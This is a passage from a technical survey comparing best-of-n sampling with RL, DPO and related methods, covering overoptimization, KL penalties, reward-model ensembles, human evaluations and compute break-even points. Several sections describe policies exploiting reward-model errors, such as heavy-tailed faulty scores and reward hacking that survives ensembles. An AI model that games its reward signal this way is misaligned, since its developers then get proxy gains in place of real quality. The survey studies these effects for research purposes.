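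Matching on KL is still useful within one method. Since the two policy sizes peaked at nearly the same KL, a developer could use the peak from a small run to decide when to stop a larger run with the same reward model and algorithm. A peak found with best-of-n would stop an RL run far too early. Comparing proxy reward at equal KL can also reveal poor training, because the exponential tilt gives the highest possible proxy reward at each KL. This comparison doesn't show which policy has more gold reward, since a policy with less proxy reward at the same KL may have more gold reward if it has exploited fewer of the reward model's errors.

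The RL curve comes from PPO with mostly default settings on one set of prompts. Monteiro Paes and colleagues later found that tuned PPO fell far below the ceiling on other tasks, so a better algorithm could produce a quite different curve.

### When a KL penalty helps and when it fails

RL normally includes a KL penalty, and Gao and colleagues also ran PPO with several penalty weights. At a given KL, penalized runs had a higher proxy reward but no measurable advantage in gold reward. A stronger penalty made the run settle at an earlier point on the same curve of gold reward against KL, just as stopping an unpenalized run early would. The researchers warn that this finding could be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters. PPO's built-in limit on the size of each update seemed to cause less overoptimization than the explicit penalty, and they did not know why.

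How much protection a penalty can give depends on the kind of error in the reward model. Suppose the proxy score is the gold reward plus independent noise, and both follow normal distributions. A fixed share of any proxy gain is then real:

share = Var(gold) / [Var(gold) + Var(noise)].

If gold reward and the noise have equal variance, half of the gain in proxy score is a gain in gold reward. Best-of-16 then raises the proxy score by 2.50 standard deviations of gold reward, and gold reward itself by 1.25. Noise of this kind makes optimization less efficient but never makes gold reward fall. Gold reward did fall in the experiments, so Gao and colleagues mainly suspect that the reward model errs on answers unlike those it was trained on. For instance, a reward model may learn that longer answers are better and keep rewarding length after extra length has stopped helping.

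Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, studied heavy-tailed reward-model errors, where extreme values are far more common than under a normal distribution. Suppose the error exceeds t with probability 1/t², whatever the answer's quality, so one answer in a trillion has an error above a million. A policy that gives such an answer once in a thousand replies, and otherwise behaves like the base policy, has an average proxy reward about 2,000 higher than the base policy's. Its KL is at most 0.001 × log(10¹²), or 0.028 nats, so the penalty is negligible, and its gold reward hardly changes. If t grows and the policy gives such answers with a frequency proportional to 1/√t, its proxy reward rises without limit while its KL shrinks toward zero. No fixed penalty weight therefore rules out such policies. However, a training run may never find an answer that appears once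 in a trillion samples, and the reward models that Kwa and colleagues examined appeared to have light tails.

A single large scoring error is enough to make best-of-n and RL behave differently, because best-of-n uses only the order of the scores. Suppose scores equal gold reward, which is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, except that a fault gives one answer in 10,000 a score of 10 regardless of quality. Best-of-n returns a mis-scored answer only when the n samples include one.

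| n | Chance of returning a faulty answer | Average gain in gold reward |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.2% | 1.76 |
| 100 | 1% | 2.48 |
| 1,000 | 10% | 2.93 |
| 10,000 | 63% | 1.42 |

Perfect KL-penalized RL would produce the exponential tilt, which multiplies the probability of a faulty answer by e^(10/β) before rescaling. With a penalty weight β of 0.5, more than 99.9% of its answers are faulty. A heavier penalty makes faulty answers rarer but also reduces the gains on ordinary answers, and the tilt gains no more than 0.66 at any weight. Clipping extreme scores before RL would remove most of this difference.

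### How much KL the preference data can support

Gao and colleagues varied the number of comparisons but found no clean law for its effect. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose that with M comparisons and a KL budget of K, the achievable gain in gold reward grows roughly as √min(log M, K).

In their theoretical model, every possible answer has its own independent, normally distributed gold reward, and a random fraction p of all answers is relevant to any given prompt. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, of which about 2pM are relevant. The data contain no information about any other answer. Even a perfect learner can therefore do no better than pick the best of about 2pM normal draws, which gains at most about σ√(2 log(2pM)). The square-root law separately limits the gain to σ√(2K). Together they give

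gain ≤ σ√(2·min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

Aouad and colleagues show that this limit is nearly reachable by taking about √(2M) answers and comparing every pair, which reveals the full ranking. For large M and K, the gain is about σ√(2·min{K, log(p√(2M))}), which is within a factor of √2 of the upper limit.

They tested the law with a 70-billion-parameter gold reward model and proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. A 4-billion-parameter language model wrote 600 answers to each of 1,000 prompts, and they paired the answers into 300 comparisons per prompt. They raised M from 600 to 300,000 by adding prompts. For each proxy, they ran best-of-n on 128 new prompts with n up to 8,192 and recorded the highest average gold reward at any n.

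For the 0.6-billion-parameter proxy, a curve based on √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks (R² = 0.992), compared with 80% for √M and 57% for M. Returns from more data therefore diminish strongly, since a 500-fold increase in M raises √(log M) by only 40%. The evidence for the square root is weaker, because plain log M explained 99.0%. For the larger proxies, √(log M) fitted better than log M by a statistically significant margin. With noisy labels, about a third of which differed from the noiseless ones, R² fell to between 0.95 and 0.96, and log M fitted slightly better for the smallest proxy.

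The law held about equally well for best-of-n and for the exponential tilt, a stand-in for RL. Aouad and colleagues computed the tilt by reweighting the 8,192 sampled answers rather than training a policy, so the result concerns ideal RL. PPO might need much more KL to reach the same gain.

Their advice is to let K grow in step with log(pM). For best-of-n, K is about log n − 1, so n should grow in proportion to the number of comparisons. The theory is less helpful for choosing the initial n. If 1% of 300,000 comparisons are relevant to a prompt, log(pM) is 8 nats, which corresponds to n of about 8,000, but the guaranteed gain stops growing at log(p√(2M)), which is 2 nats, or n of about 20. Developers also don't know p, so they still have to find the best n by testing.

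### Coverage and pessimism

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, explain the decline at large n without assuming any particular distribution of rewards. They compare best-of-n with some better policy π* that one would like to match, and ask how much true reward best-of-n loses. The answer depends on the reward model's mean squared error on the base policy's answers, ε², and on how well the base policy covers the answers that π* would give. They measure coverage by

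C = average of π*(y)/π₀(y) over answers y drawn from π*.

A low C means good coverage. If the base policy is right 5% of the time and π* is the same policy restricted to right answers, each right answer is 20 times as likely under π* as under the base policy, so C is 20.

For rewards between 0 and 1, leaving out constants and logarithms, the loss of best-of-n is at most about

C/n + √(n·ε²).

The first term falls with n because a larger batch is more likely to contain an answer as good as those of π*. The second term grows with n because best-of-n can make an answer at most n times as likely as before, so if the average squared error on base answers is ε², the average on selected answers can be as high as n·ε². With C = 20 and ε = 0.001, the sum is 0.21 at n = 100, 0.05 at n = 1,000 and 0.10 at n = 10,000.

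No method can guarantee a loss much below √(C·ε²), which is about 0.004 in this example. Best-of-n cannot always come close to that. Huang and colleagues construct cases where its loss is of order ε^(2/3) for every n, which is ten times ε when ε = 0.001. This happens because a larger n makes the samples more likely to include a good answer, but also makes best-of-n more likely to select a bad one that the reward model overrates.

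Their alternative, InferenceTimePessimism, gives these jobs to two separate settings. It aims to sample from the distribution

π(y) = π₀(y) · max{0, (r(y) − λ)/β},

which is the optimum of RL with a χ² penalty, a penalty on the squared change in relative probabilities, in place of KL. An answer's probability now grows linearly with its score, where the KL version grows exponentially, and answers scoring below λ drop out. The algorithm draws n answers and uses their scores to find the λ that makes the probabilities add up to 1. It then goes through a batch of answers, accepts each with a probability proportional to its weight, and returns the first one it accepts.

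For the four equally likely answers A to D, with scores of 0.7, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2, setting β to 0.2 gives a λ of 0.233 and probabilities of 58% for A, 8% for B, 33% for C and 0 for D. Best-of-n returns A almost every time once n is large, but the pessimistic rule keeps A at 58%, and a larger n only makes the approximation more accurate. When rewards lie between 0 and 1, no answer can become more than about 1/β times as likely. With the right β, the loss matches the best possible order, √(C·ε²), but choosing that β requires knowing both C and ε.

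Huang and colleagues tested best-of-n and the pessimistic method on math and science questions with four reward models. With Phi-3-Mini as the base policy and the weakest reward model, best-of-8,192 lowered accuracy on grade-school math problems by 5.6% relative to a single sample, while the pessimistic method raised it by 0.9%. With the largest reward model, best-of-n raised accuracy by 13.1% and the pessimistic method by 12.4%. Many of the differences were within the margin of error. The comparison also favored the pessimistic method, because the researchers reported its results at the best β but fixed n at 8,192 for best-of-n.

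### When tuned best-of-n is close to optimal

Sriraman and Block (2026) view best-of-n more favorably in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*. Like Gui and colleagues, they measure success by win rate instead of average reward. They also object to measuring the reward model's quality by squared error, because doubling every score changes the squared error but not the answer that best-of-n returns. They instead use ε_pw, the probability that the reward model misranks two random answers from the base model.

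By this measure, the loss from overoptimization is at most of order n·ε_pw·log(1/ε_pw). A second term accounts for good answers that n samples are unlikely to include. Sriraman and Block prove that no method based on sampling and scoring can improve on this guarantee by more than a logarithmic factor, so properly tuned best-of-n is nearly optimal for win rate.

The two papers do not contradict each other, because the 2025 lower bounds rely on rare answers whose true reward is very different from their score, and rare answers have little effect on win rate. A developer who wants people to prefer the answers more often has little reason to replace tuned best-of-n. Where an occasional answer can be disastrously bad, average reward matters more than win rate, and the case for pessimism is stronger. Both results are worst-case guarantees, and the win-rate bound is too loose to be very informative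 about today's reward models. Even if ε_pw were only 5%, its first term would exceed 1 at n = 7, and no loss in win rate can be larger than 1.

Tuning remains necessary, because the first term grows with n. To remove this need, Sriraman and Block propose drawing n answers, ranking them by score and returning a random one from the top 1/m. With n = 1,000 and m = 10, the system picks from the best 100. However large n is, no answer becomes more than about m times as likely as it was before selection. For large n, this amounts to sampling until an answer passes a fixed score, which is the procedure that Beirami and colleagues compared with best-of-n. It therefore also needs more KL than best-of-n for the same win rate. Sriraman and Block report no experiments, and they expect ordinary best-of-n to stay dominant wherever n can be tuned.

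### Softer selection, penalties and ensembles

Soft best-of-n, which picks among the n answers with probability proportional to e^(r/λ), also limits the damage from a large n. Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2025), in *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens*, prove that for rewards between 0 and 1 its KL divergence is at most

log[n / (1 + (n−1)e^(−1/λ))].

This bound levels off at 1/λ as n grows, so with λ = 0.2 the KL never exceeds 5 nats. They also bound the loss of true reward. The bound for ordinary best-of-n depends on the reward model's largest error on any answer, while the bound for the soft version depends on an average that gives extra weight to large errors. However, soft selection sometimes passes over the best answer, and best-of-n has the better bound when the reward model is accurate. A small experiment tested a 1-billion-parameter model on prompts designed to provoke harmful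 answers. Quality fell at large n when the reward model was weak, and soft selection reduced the fall.

Regularized best-of-n keeps the deterministic choice but subtracts a penalty from each answer's score. *Evaluation of Best-of-N Sampling Strategies for Language Model Alignment* (Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues, 2025) compared several penalties, using 128 answers per prompt, five proxy reward models and a sixth as the gold standard. It measured win rates against ordinary best-of-n, so 50% means no improvement.

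- A penalty on answers that differ in meaning from the rest of the batch won between 49.0% and 62.2% of the time.
- A penalty on short answers won between 49.9% and 54.8%.
- A penalty on answers that are improbable under the base policy, the counterpart of the KL penalty in RL, never won more than 50% and fell as low as 13.9%.

Most of the gains were within three points. The 62.2% came from a proxy whose ranking correlated at only 0.09 with the gold ranking. With that proxy, even a randomly chosen answer beat best-of-n 52.7% of the time. The KL-style penalty probably did badly because language models give short texts higher probabilities, so it favors brevity over quality. A randomized version of the penalty is guaranteed in theory to protect against worst-case reward errors within certain limits, yet its win rates were only 1.4% to 42.3%. Ichihara and colleagues suggest that the actual errors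 may have been larger than the guarantee covers.

Another approach is to improve the scores themselves. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2024) trained several reward models and combined their scores cautiously, for example by taking the lowest. If three models score an answer 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1, it counts as 0.1, so an answer needs a high score from every model to be selected. The researchers repeated the 2022 setup, with and without errors in 25% of the labels. Ensembles nearly eliminated overoptimization in best-of-n. In PPO they reduced it, and adding a small KL penalty prevented it without reducing performance. This suggests that when the reward model is harder to exploit, the penalty can do more than stop training early.

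Ensembles only help where the reward models disagree. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein et al., 2023) found that some forms of reward hacking survived because all the models in the ensemble made similar errors.

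## Best-of-n and RL compared by human raters and on benchmarks

The overoptimization experiments used a large reward model in place of human judges. Fewer comparisons have used real judges, and most of those date from 2020 to 2023, when models were far weaker than today's. Nakano and colleagues made the first clear one in 2021. They optimized the same language model against the same reward model using best-of-n and RL, and asked people which answers they preferred.

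### WebGPT

WebGPT is a version of GPT-3 that answers questions using a text-only web browser. The model reads the question and the current page, then issues a command such as a search, a click or a quotation. After at most 100 commands, it writes an answer that cites the passages it collected. The base policy is GPT-3 trained to imitate about 6,000 sessions in which people did this task. The researchers also collected about 21,500 human comparisons between pairs of answers and used about 16,000 of them to train reward models. Nearly all the questions came from ELI5, a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations.

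For best-of-n, the base policy answered each question 4, 16 or 64 times, browsing again each time, and the reward model picked one answer. For RL, PPO trained the base policy on the reward model's scores with a KL penalty. At the largest size, 175 billion parameters, raters preferred best-of-64 to a single answer from the base policy 68% of the time, and the RL model's answer to the base policy's 58% of the time.

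On the reward model's scale, where a gap of 1 predicts that raters will prefer the higher-scoring answer 73% of the time, these win rates correspond to gains of 0.75 for best-of-64 and 0.32 for RL. If human preferences follow that scale, raters would choose the best-of-64 answer over the RL answer about 61% of the time. Best-of-64 also stayed closer to the base policy, with a KL divergence of at most 3.2 nats, compared with about 12 nats when the researchers stopped the RL run. Still, its 68% win rate is far below the 98.5% it would have if the reward model were the judge.

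Combining the methods added little, as raters liked the best of several answers from the RL model about as much as best-of-n answers from the base policy. Nakano and colleagues suggested two reasons. Both methods optimize the same reward model, so a second round of optimization can exploit its errors further. RL also makes a model's answers less varied, so selecting among them helps less. They proposed training a model specifically for use with best-of-n, an idea that later researchers took up.

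### Why best-of-64 beat RL

Nakano and colleagues list four possible explanations for the result but did not test them separately. Some of their other findings bear on each.

One explanation is that best-of-64 used more compute per question, since the headline figures compare 64 attempts with one. With one attempt each, the RL model won 58% of the time, and the two models roughly tied when both used selection with the same number of attempts. However, best-of-n can help with far fewer than 64 attempts. According to OpenAI, best-of-4 gave a significant boost.

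Another advantage of best-of-64 is hindsight. A web search may turn up a perfect page or nothing useful. Best-of-64 can visit many more sites and judge afterwards which visit went well, while a single RL attempt has to use whatever it finds. During RL training, the answering stage explained slightly more of the variation in reward scores than the browsing stage, so browsing probably contributed a good part of the variation that selection could exploit, though not most of it. A chatbot answering from memory would not have this advantage.

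The reward model's training data may also have favored selection, because most of it came from the base policy and from best-of-n. To check this reward model, the researchers trained a second one on separate comparisons. The second model predicted human preferences for best-of-n well up to n = 64, but they considered it a good predictor only for models that had not gone through RL. This is some evidence for the explanation, since one would expect the same result if RL had found answers that both reward models overrate. More comparisons of RL answers might have helped. In earlier summarization work, Stiennon and colleagues trained their final reward models on more than 8,000 pairs in which both summaries came from PPO models.

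Finally, best-of-n needs very little tuning compared with RL. Human evaluations were slow and noisy, so Nakano and colleagues used them sparingly and compared only a couple of KL limits for the largest model. The PPO run for that model stopped after 18 iterations. Better settings might have narrowed the gap between RL and best-of-n but may not have closed it, since Monteiro Paes and colleagues later found that even tuned PPO fell far short of the best possible reward on other tasks.

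### The effect of tuning the baseline

The gap between RL and the base policy was larger before Nakano and colleagues tuned the base policy's sampling temperature and the number of passes over the demonstrations. Temperature controls how often a model picks less likely words, and at 0 the model always picks the most likely one. This tuning closed much of the gap, and the 58% reflects what remained.

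Developers often stop imitation training when the model's error on unseen demonstrations is lowest. In WebGPT, the reward model's score usually kept rising after that point, so the researchers trained for longer, making three passes over the demonstrations for the 175-billion-parameter model. They chose a temperature of 0.8 using human evaluations.

Temperature can easily distort a comparison with RL. RL tends to concentrate a model's probability on fewer answers, and lowering the temperature does the same without extra compute. If the base policy is sampled at too high a temperature, RL will appear to provide an improvement that lowering the temperature would have provided.

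*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) reports a human study that shows how much sampling temperature can matter. Raters compared each summary with one from a PPO model sampled at temperature 0, its best setting. The same PPO model sampled at temperature 1 won only 17% of the time, while a supervised model with no preference training, sampled at 0.25, won 43%. The poor temperature therefore hurt performance much more than the lack of preference training did. The study was small, with 199 respondents for the first comparison and 122 for the second. When GPT-4 judged the second comparison, the supervised model won only 27% or 32% of the time, depending on the prompt, so PPO's advantage appeared larger than it did with human raters.

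### More samples or a larger model

A developer with more compute per question can sample more answers or use a larger model. Nakano and colleagues compared the two options with models of 760 million, 13 billion and 175 billion parameters, and measured quality by the second reward model's score.

They estimated the score for many values of n without running best-of-n separately for each. Suppose they have N answers to a question, ranked from worst to best by the reward model that does the selecting. The answer at rank i wins whenever a batch of n contains it and n − 1 of the i − 1 answers below it. The best-of-n score is therefore the weighted average

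Σ [C(i−1, n−1) / C(N, n)] · vᵢ, with i running from n to N,

where vᵢ is the second reward model's score for the answer at rank i, and C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. With four answers and n = 2, this gives (v₂ + 2v₃ + 3v₄)/6. The worst answer never wins, and the best one wins in half of the six possible pairs.

The researchers then looked for the compute-efficient frontier, the combinations of model size and n that no combination using less compute can match. They found that some best-of-n sampling was generally worthwhile, but not too much. They chose the 760M best-of-4, 13B best-of-16 and 175B best-of-64 models from the frontier.

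If compute is proportional to the number of parameters times the number of answers, each of these three uses 50 to 70 times as much compute as the one before. The frontier shows the best way to use a given amount of compute. For instance, sixteen answers from the 13-billion-parameter model take about a fifth more compute than one answer from the 175-billion-parameter model, and should score higher because 13B best-of-16 lies on the estimated frontier.

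The frontier covers only inference compute, not training compute, and includes no RL model. A rough comparison between RL and increasing model size is still possible. Doubling the number of parameters raised the base policy's score by about 0.09, so going from 13 billion to 175 billion parameters would add about 0.34, close to the 0.32 that RL added at the largest size. RL thus improved the score about as much as a thirteenfold increase in model size would, without using more compute per answer. This fits the researchers' view that RL helps when inference compute is limited.

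### Summaries at equal reward

Stiennon and colleagues had compared the methods a year earlier, in an appendix. They ran best-of-n with up to 2,048 summaries per post from a 1.3-billion-parameter supervised model, and trained PPO models with different KL penalties. They reported that labelers judged the two methods' summaries to be of similar quality at the same average reward, but did not include the data.

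PPO moved much further from the base policy than best-of-n did. With penalty weights of 0.10, 0.07 and 0.05, the PPO models reached KLs of 3.8, 9.4 and 19.0 nats. In the comparison data, labelers compared these models with best-of-8, best-of-64 and best-of-512, whose KLs are 1.2, 3.2 and 5.2 nats by the usual formula. If the researchers paired models of similar strength, PPO used roughly three to four times as much KL for the same result.

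This comparison used the same base policy and proxy reward for both methods, but did not match their KL or compute. It suggests that PPO's extra KL neither helped nor hurt the summaries, as far as labelers could tell. Gao and colleagues later found a similar result when they plotted gold reward against proxy reward.

### AlpacaFarm

In *AlpacaFarm*, Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) ranked PPO above best-of-n, the reverse of WebGPT's result. They fine-tuned Meta's LLaMA 7B on 10,000 demonstrations, collected human preferences between pairs of the fine-tuned model's answers to another 10,000 instructions, and trained a reward model on these preferences. Crowdworkers compared each method's answers to 805 instructions with those of Davinci003, an OpenAI model. PPO won 55.1% of the time, best-of-n 50.7% and the fine-tuned model alone 44.3%.

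PPO's lead over best-of-n is suggestive but not conclusive. Each win rate has a standard error of about 1.8 percentage points, so the 4.4-point gap is a little under two standard errors of the difference. The models had no browser, which fits the idea that best-of-n benefited in WebGPT from judging web pages in hindsight, but the two studies also differed in model size, reward model and type of question.

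The size of n is unclear. The main results list the method as best-of-1,024, while another table lists what appears to be the same result, rounded to 51%, as best-of-16. An appendix puts the best n at about 16. Sampling 1,024 answers takes 64 times as much compute as sampling 16. PPO reached its best performance after less than two hours of training on a machine with eight GPUs, and then needed only one answer per question. The study therefore matched the base policy and the preference data, but not inference compute or total compute.

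The methods also differed in sampling temperature. Dubois and colleagues used 1.0 for best-of-n, because more varied candidates gave better results, and 0.7 for everything else. Best-of-n's gain of 6.4 points over the base policy therefore reflects the higher temperature as well as the selection.

Best-of-16 and PPO also made answers much longer. The base policy's answers averaged 278 characters, compared with 565 for best-of-16, 683 for PPO after 40 steps and 624 for PPO after 80. Crowdworkers preferred the longer of two answers 62% of the time. When asked "Who made Berlin?", the base policy answered in one sentence that the German people did. The PPO model wrote a short history that wrongly called Otto von Bismarck, Germany's first chancellor, the mayor of Berlin. Dubois and colleagues say they can't tell whether the optimized models are more factually accurate.

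Length can explain a sizable part of a measured gain. When Stiennon and colleagues corrected for it, the gap between their 6.7-billion-parameter RLHF model and the supervised one shrank by about a third. The AlpacaFarm win rates are not corrected for length, so some of PPO's lead over best-of-16 may come from its longer answers.

The ranking also depended on how consistent the preference labels were. Dubois and colleagues repeated the experiment with language models in place of human raters. When a single GPT-4 prompt supplied all the preferences, best-of-1,024 did much better than PPO. When they instead used 13 different simulated raters and reversed a quarter of the training labels at random, PPO led slightly, 46.8% to 45.0%, as it had with human raters. Very consistent labels are easier for a reward model to learn, so best-of-n can use a large n without the decline that noisy labels cause.

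### Best-of-128 as a stand-in for PPO

*Direct Preference Optimization* introduced a training method of the same name, usually shortened to DPO, which learns from preference pairs without a separate reward model or an RL loop. It starts from the exponential tilt's formula solved for the reward, β log[π(y)/π₀(y)] + β log Z. The second term is the same for every answer to a prompt, so it cancels when one answer's reward is subtracted from another's. Putting this expression into the reward model's loss gives a loss for the language model itself:

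−log σ(β log[π(w)/π₀(w)] − β log[π(l)/π₀(l)]),

where w is the preferred answer and l the other one. Training on this loss makes w more probable and l less probable, relative to the base policy. DPO therefore has the same theoretical optimum as KL-penalized RL. In a test on film reviews where the true reward was known, it earned more reward than PPO at every KL, even when PPO trained on the true reward.

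The paper used best-of-n as a baseline in two larger experiments, with GPT-4 as the judge. On summaries of Reddit posts, DPO beat human-written summaries about 61% of the time, compared with 57% for PPO, each at its best temperature. Best-of-n's highest win rate was below DPO's. On single-turn dialogue with a 2.8-billion-parameter model, DPO matched or beat best-of-128. The gains from best-of-n leveled off between 64 and 128 samples.

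The dialogue experiment had no working PPO model. The researchers tried a public one but found no prompt or temperature with which it beat the base model. They therefore used best-of-128 as a rough proxy for PPO, partly because both optimize the same reward. This assumes that best-of-n and PPO perform roughly the same, which WebGPT and AlpacaFarm had tested with opposite results. The experiment can show that DPO is competitive with best-of-128, but not how RL compares with either.

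Best-of-n and DPO used the same preference data, and the researchers tried several temperatures for each. Compute was far from equal, since best-of-128 generated 128 answers to every query and DPO generated one, but the comparison did not count the compute used to train DPO. The researchers called best-of-n impractical even at moderate n.

### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

Recent studies mostly compare selection with DPO rather than PPO. Faria and Smith (2025), in *Sample, Don't Search*, started from Tülu 3 8B, an open model with published supervised and DPO versions. Its developers also released a reward model trained on the preference data used for DPO, so selection and DPO could start from the same model and use the same kind of information.

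Faria and Smith's own method, QAlign, revises an answer step by step. At each step, the model cuts the current answer at a random point and writes a new ending. The new version replaces the old one with probability

min{1, exp[(r_new − r_old)/β] · (old length/new length)}.

With β at 0.5, a new version of equal length that scores 0.5 lower has a 37% chance of replacing the old answer, while one that scores higher always replaces it. Over many steps, the answers approach the exponential tilt, so more compute brings QAlign closer to a fixed target, whereas a larger n in best-of-n keeps selecting for higher proxy reward. QAlign then returns the most common final answer or, for open-ended tasks, the text most similar to the others.

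The table gives accuracy in percent with 1,024 samples per question. The first two columns are mathematics tests, TruthfulQA has misleading questions, MMLU-Redux covers general and academic knowledge, and IFEval tests whether a model follows detailed instructions. Voting means taking the most common answer, without a reward model.

| Method | MATH500 | GSM8K | TruthfulQA | MMLU-Redux | IFEval | Average |
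|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised model, best-of-n | 31.6 | 74.3 | 45.3 | 57.1 | 59.3 | 53.5 |
| Supervised model, voting | 49.4 | 86.3 | 43.7 | 59.4 | 72.6 | 62.3 |
| Supervised model, voting weighted by reward | 53.0 | 85.2 | 46.1 | 62.2 | 49.5 | 59.2 |
| Supervised model, QAlign | 58.0 | 87.8 | 51.5 | 62.5 | 75.4 | 67.1 |
| DPO model, voting | 55.8 | 87.9 | 45.4 | 62.7 | 76.2 | 65.6 |

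Best-of-n has the lowest average, nearly nine points below simple voting. QAlign did much better with the same supervised model and reward model, so repeated sampling itself was not the cause. The fixed n of 1,024 also disadvantages best-of-n, whose accuracy had peaked at a smaller n. In a separate experiment with a reward model trained for mathematics, best-of-n was temporarily ahead of QAlign before its error rate began to rise.

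The two voting rows without reward weights differ only in the model that wrote the answers, so they isolate the effect of DPO training, which added 3.3 points on average. QAlign gained more without changing the model's weights, but its lead over the DPO model comes entirely from MATH500 and TruthfulQA. The DPO model is slightly ahead on the other three tests. The table has no row for QAlign or best-of-n applied to the DPO model, so it doesn't show whether the gains from training and from selection by reward can be combined.

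Faria and Smith's comparison is one of the more careful ones because they plot accuracy against inference compute. QAlign rewrites only half an answer on average, so it generates about half as much text as independent sampling for the same number of samples. However, it has to produce samples one after another, so users wait longer. The plot leaves out the compute used for DPO training, roughly 1.75×10¹⁹ arithmetic operations.

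Best-of-n looks stronger in *Inference-Time Nash Alignment* (2026). On Reddit summaries, its win rate rose from 62.9% with one sample to 73.5% with 64, close to that of a Llama 3 model trained with DPO. Draws counted as half a win. The DPO model was trained on two general preference datasets, so the test did not compare the two methods with the same training data.

Two other papers test more elaborate inference methods against DPO. In *Test-Time Preference Optimization* (2025), a model repeatedly revises its answers using written feedback based on reward scores. After two rounds, a supervised Llama 3.1 70B model scored at least as high as its DPO and Instruct versions. The scores came from the same reward model that guided the revisions, which favors the method. *LLMdoctor* (2026) used GPT-4o as the judge on dialogue prompts. Three earlier inference methods, ARGS, Transfer-Q and CARDS, won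 26%, 33% and 42% of the time against DPO, while the paper's own method won 61%.

Automatic judges need care in such comparisons because selection can favor answers that the judge gets wrong. Bhatnagar warns that, for image generators, a metric that is accurate on single images may be inaccurate on the images a search picks, and that the choice of judge can reverse a result. Bhatnagar therefore had people check both random images and those that best-of-n selected.

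Few recent studies compare RLHF with best-of-n, and this literature still lacks a comparison that matches their total compute (training plus inference). Bhatnagar's November 2026 survey of related work cites only two papers that compare best-of-n and RL for language models on a learned reward.

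## Counting samples at inference against training compute

To compare the methods at equal total compute, one must measure the one-time compute of RL training and the per-query compute of best-of-n in the same unit. This is usually the FLOP, a single arithmetic operation such as an addition or a multiplication. One can then calculate the break-even point, the number of queries after which RL has used less compute than best-of-n.

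### What an RL run costs

When a language model reads or writes a token, each parameter is used in about one multiplication and one addition, so this forward pass takes about 2 FLOP per parameter. Training on a token takes about 6. *Learning-Zone Energy* (2026), a paper on making RL more efficient, divides the 6 into 2 for the forward pass and 4 for the backward pass, which calculates how each weight should change.

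Each PPO iteration makes six calls to four models, including the one being trained, according to *ReaL* (2024), which presents a system for faster RLHF. The table applies the 2-and-6 rule to each call, assuming that all four models are the same size.

| Step in PPO | FLOP per parameter per token |
|---|---|
| The policy writes an answer | 2 |
| The reward model scores it | 2 |
| The value function predicts the score | 2 |
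| The base policy computes its probabilities for the KL penalty | 2 |
| Policy update | 6 |
| Value function update | 6 |
| Total | 20 |

GRPO has no value function, which lowers the total to 12. Many GRPO runs also drop the KL penalty, which lowers it to 10. Replacing the reward model with a program that checks the answers lowers it further to 8.

As an illustration, suppose that the models have 8 billion parameters each and that answers average 500 tokens. The run samples 200,000 answers, called rollouts, and uses each for one update. Training then costs

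20 × (8×10⁹) × 500 × 200,000 = 1.6×10¹⁹ FLOP.

This is a small run. *Learning-Zone Energy* estimates, using its own formula, that ordinary GRPO runs on models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters take between 4.9×10¹⁹ and 2.9×10²⁰ FLOP. Training the largest InstructGPT model with RLHF took 60 petaflop/s-days, or about 5.2×10²¹ FLOP.

### The break-even point

Best-of-n needs n generations and n scorings for each query, and each costs 2 FLOP per parameter per token. In the example, best-of-16 therefore costs 16 × 4 × (8×10⁹) × 500, or 2.56×10¹⁴ FLOP. The RL-trained model writes one answer without scoring it, which costs 8×10¹² FLOP. Dividing the cost of training by the extra cost per query gives

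break-even point = 1.6×10¹⁹ / (2.56×10¹⁴ − 0.08×10¹⁴) ≈ 65,000 queries.

Bhatnagar uses the same formula for image generators, but measures GPU time instead of FLOPs. For InstructGPT, assuming 500-token answers and ignoring the compute for scoring, best-of-16 would use as much total compute as RLHF after about two million queries.

The formula omits reward model training because both methods need it. It no longer cancels out if RL requires extra comparisons, as when Stiennon and colleagues collected labels on summaries from their PPO models. Best-of-n also must run the reward model for every query, while an RL-trained model can answer without it.

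When all the models are the same size and answers keep the same length, model size and answer length cancel, and the break-even point for R rollouts is 10R/(2n − 1). A larger model raises training and inference compute by the same factor, so its break-even point comes later only if it needs more rollouts.

The formula compares compute without accounting for quality. For a fair comparison, n has to be the exchange rate, the number of base samples that match one RL sample. In the example, RL breaks even at 286,000 queries if the exchange rate is four and at 16,000 if it is 64. For models that draw pictures by writing programs, the low end of the estimate is a million, and at that rate a training run of this size would break even on a single query.

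### Tuning, testing and idle hardware

Developers rarely get a good model from their first RL run. If they try ten settings at full length and keep one model, the break-even point in the example rises to about 650,000 queries. With best-of-n, they can reuse the same samples to test several values of n.

Validation also adds to training compute. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to practical lessons from RL, reports that one round of validation on multi-turn tasks uses about 72 times as much compute as a training step and adds 40% to 70% to the compute for a run. That would move the example's break-even point to between 90,000 and 110,000 queries. The guide also identifies only one coding dataset on which RL reliably helps a 14-billion-parameter model, and a run that brings no improvement never breaks even.

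Some developers update on the same answers several times. Each further pass adds 12 FLOP per parameter per token but requires no new generation or scoring, so the total rises from 20 with one pass to 56 with four.

FLOPs also understate how long generation takes. Writing the answers accounts for 10% of the FLOPs in the PPO table, but *RLHFSpec* (2025), a paper on speeding up this stage, puts it at more than 68.4% of the running time. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives 60% to 70%. A model writes one token at a time and reads all its weights from memory at every step, which leaves much of the GPU's arithmetic capacity idle. Training uses more of that capacity because it can process all the tokens of a finished answer together.

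Counting GPU time therefore makes best-of-n look worse, because most of its work is generation. If generation takes 68.4% of an RL run's GPU time, a run with 200,000 rollouts takes as much GPU time as generating about 292,000 answers. Best-of-16 generates 15 extra answers per query, so the break-even point drops to roughly 19,500 queries, less than a third of the FLOP figure. This assumes that generating an answer takes as long in deployment as in training, and it ignores scoring time.

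### How the denominator decides the winner

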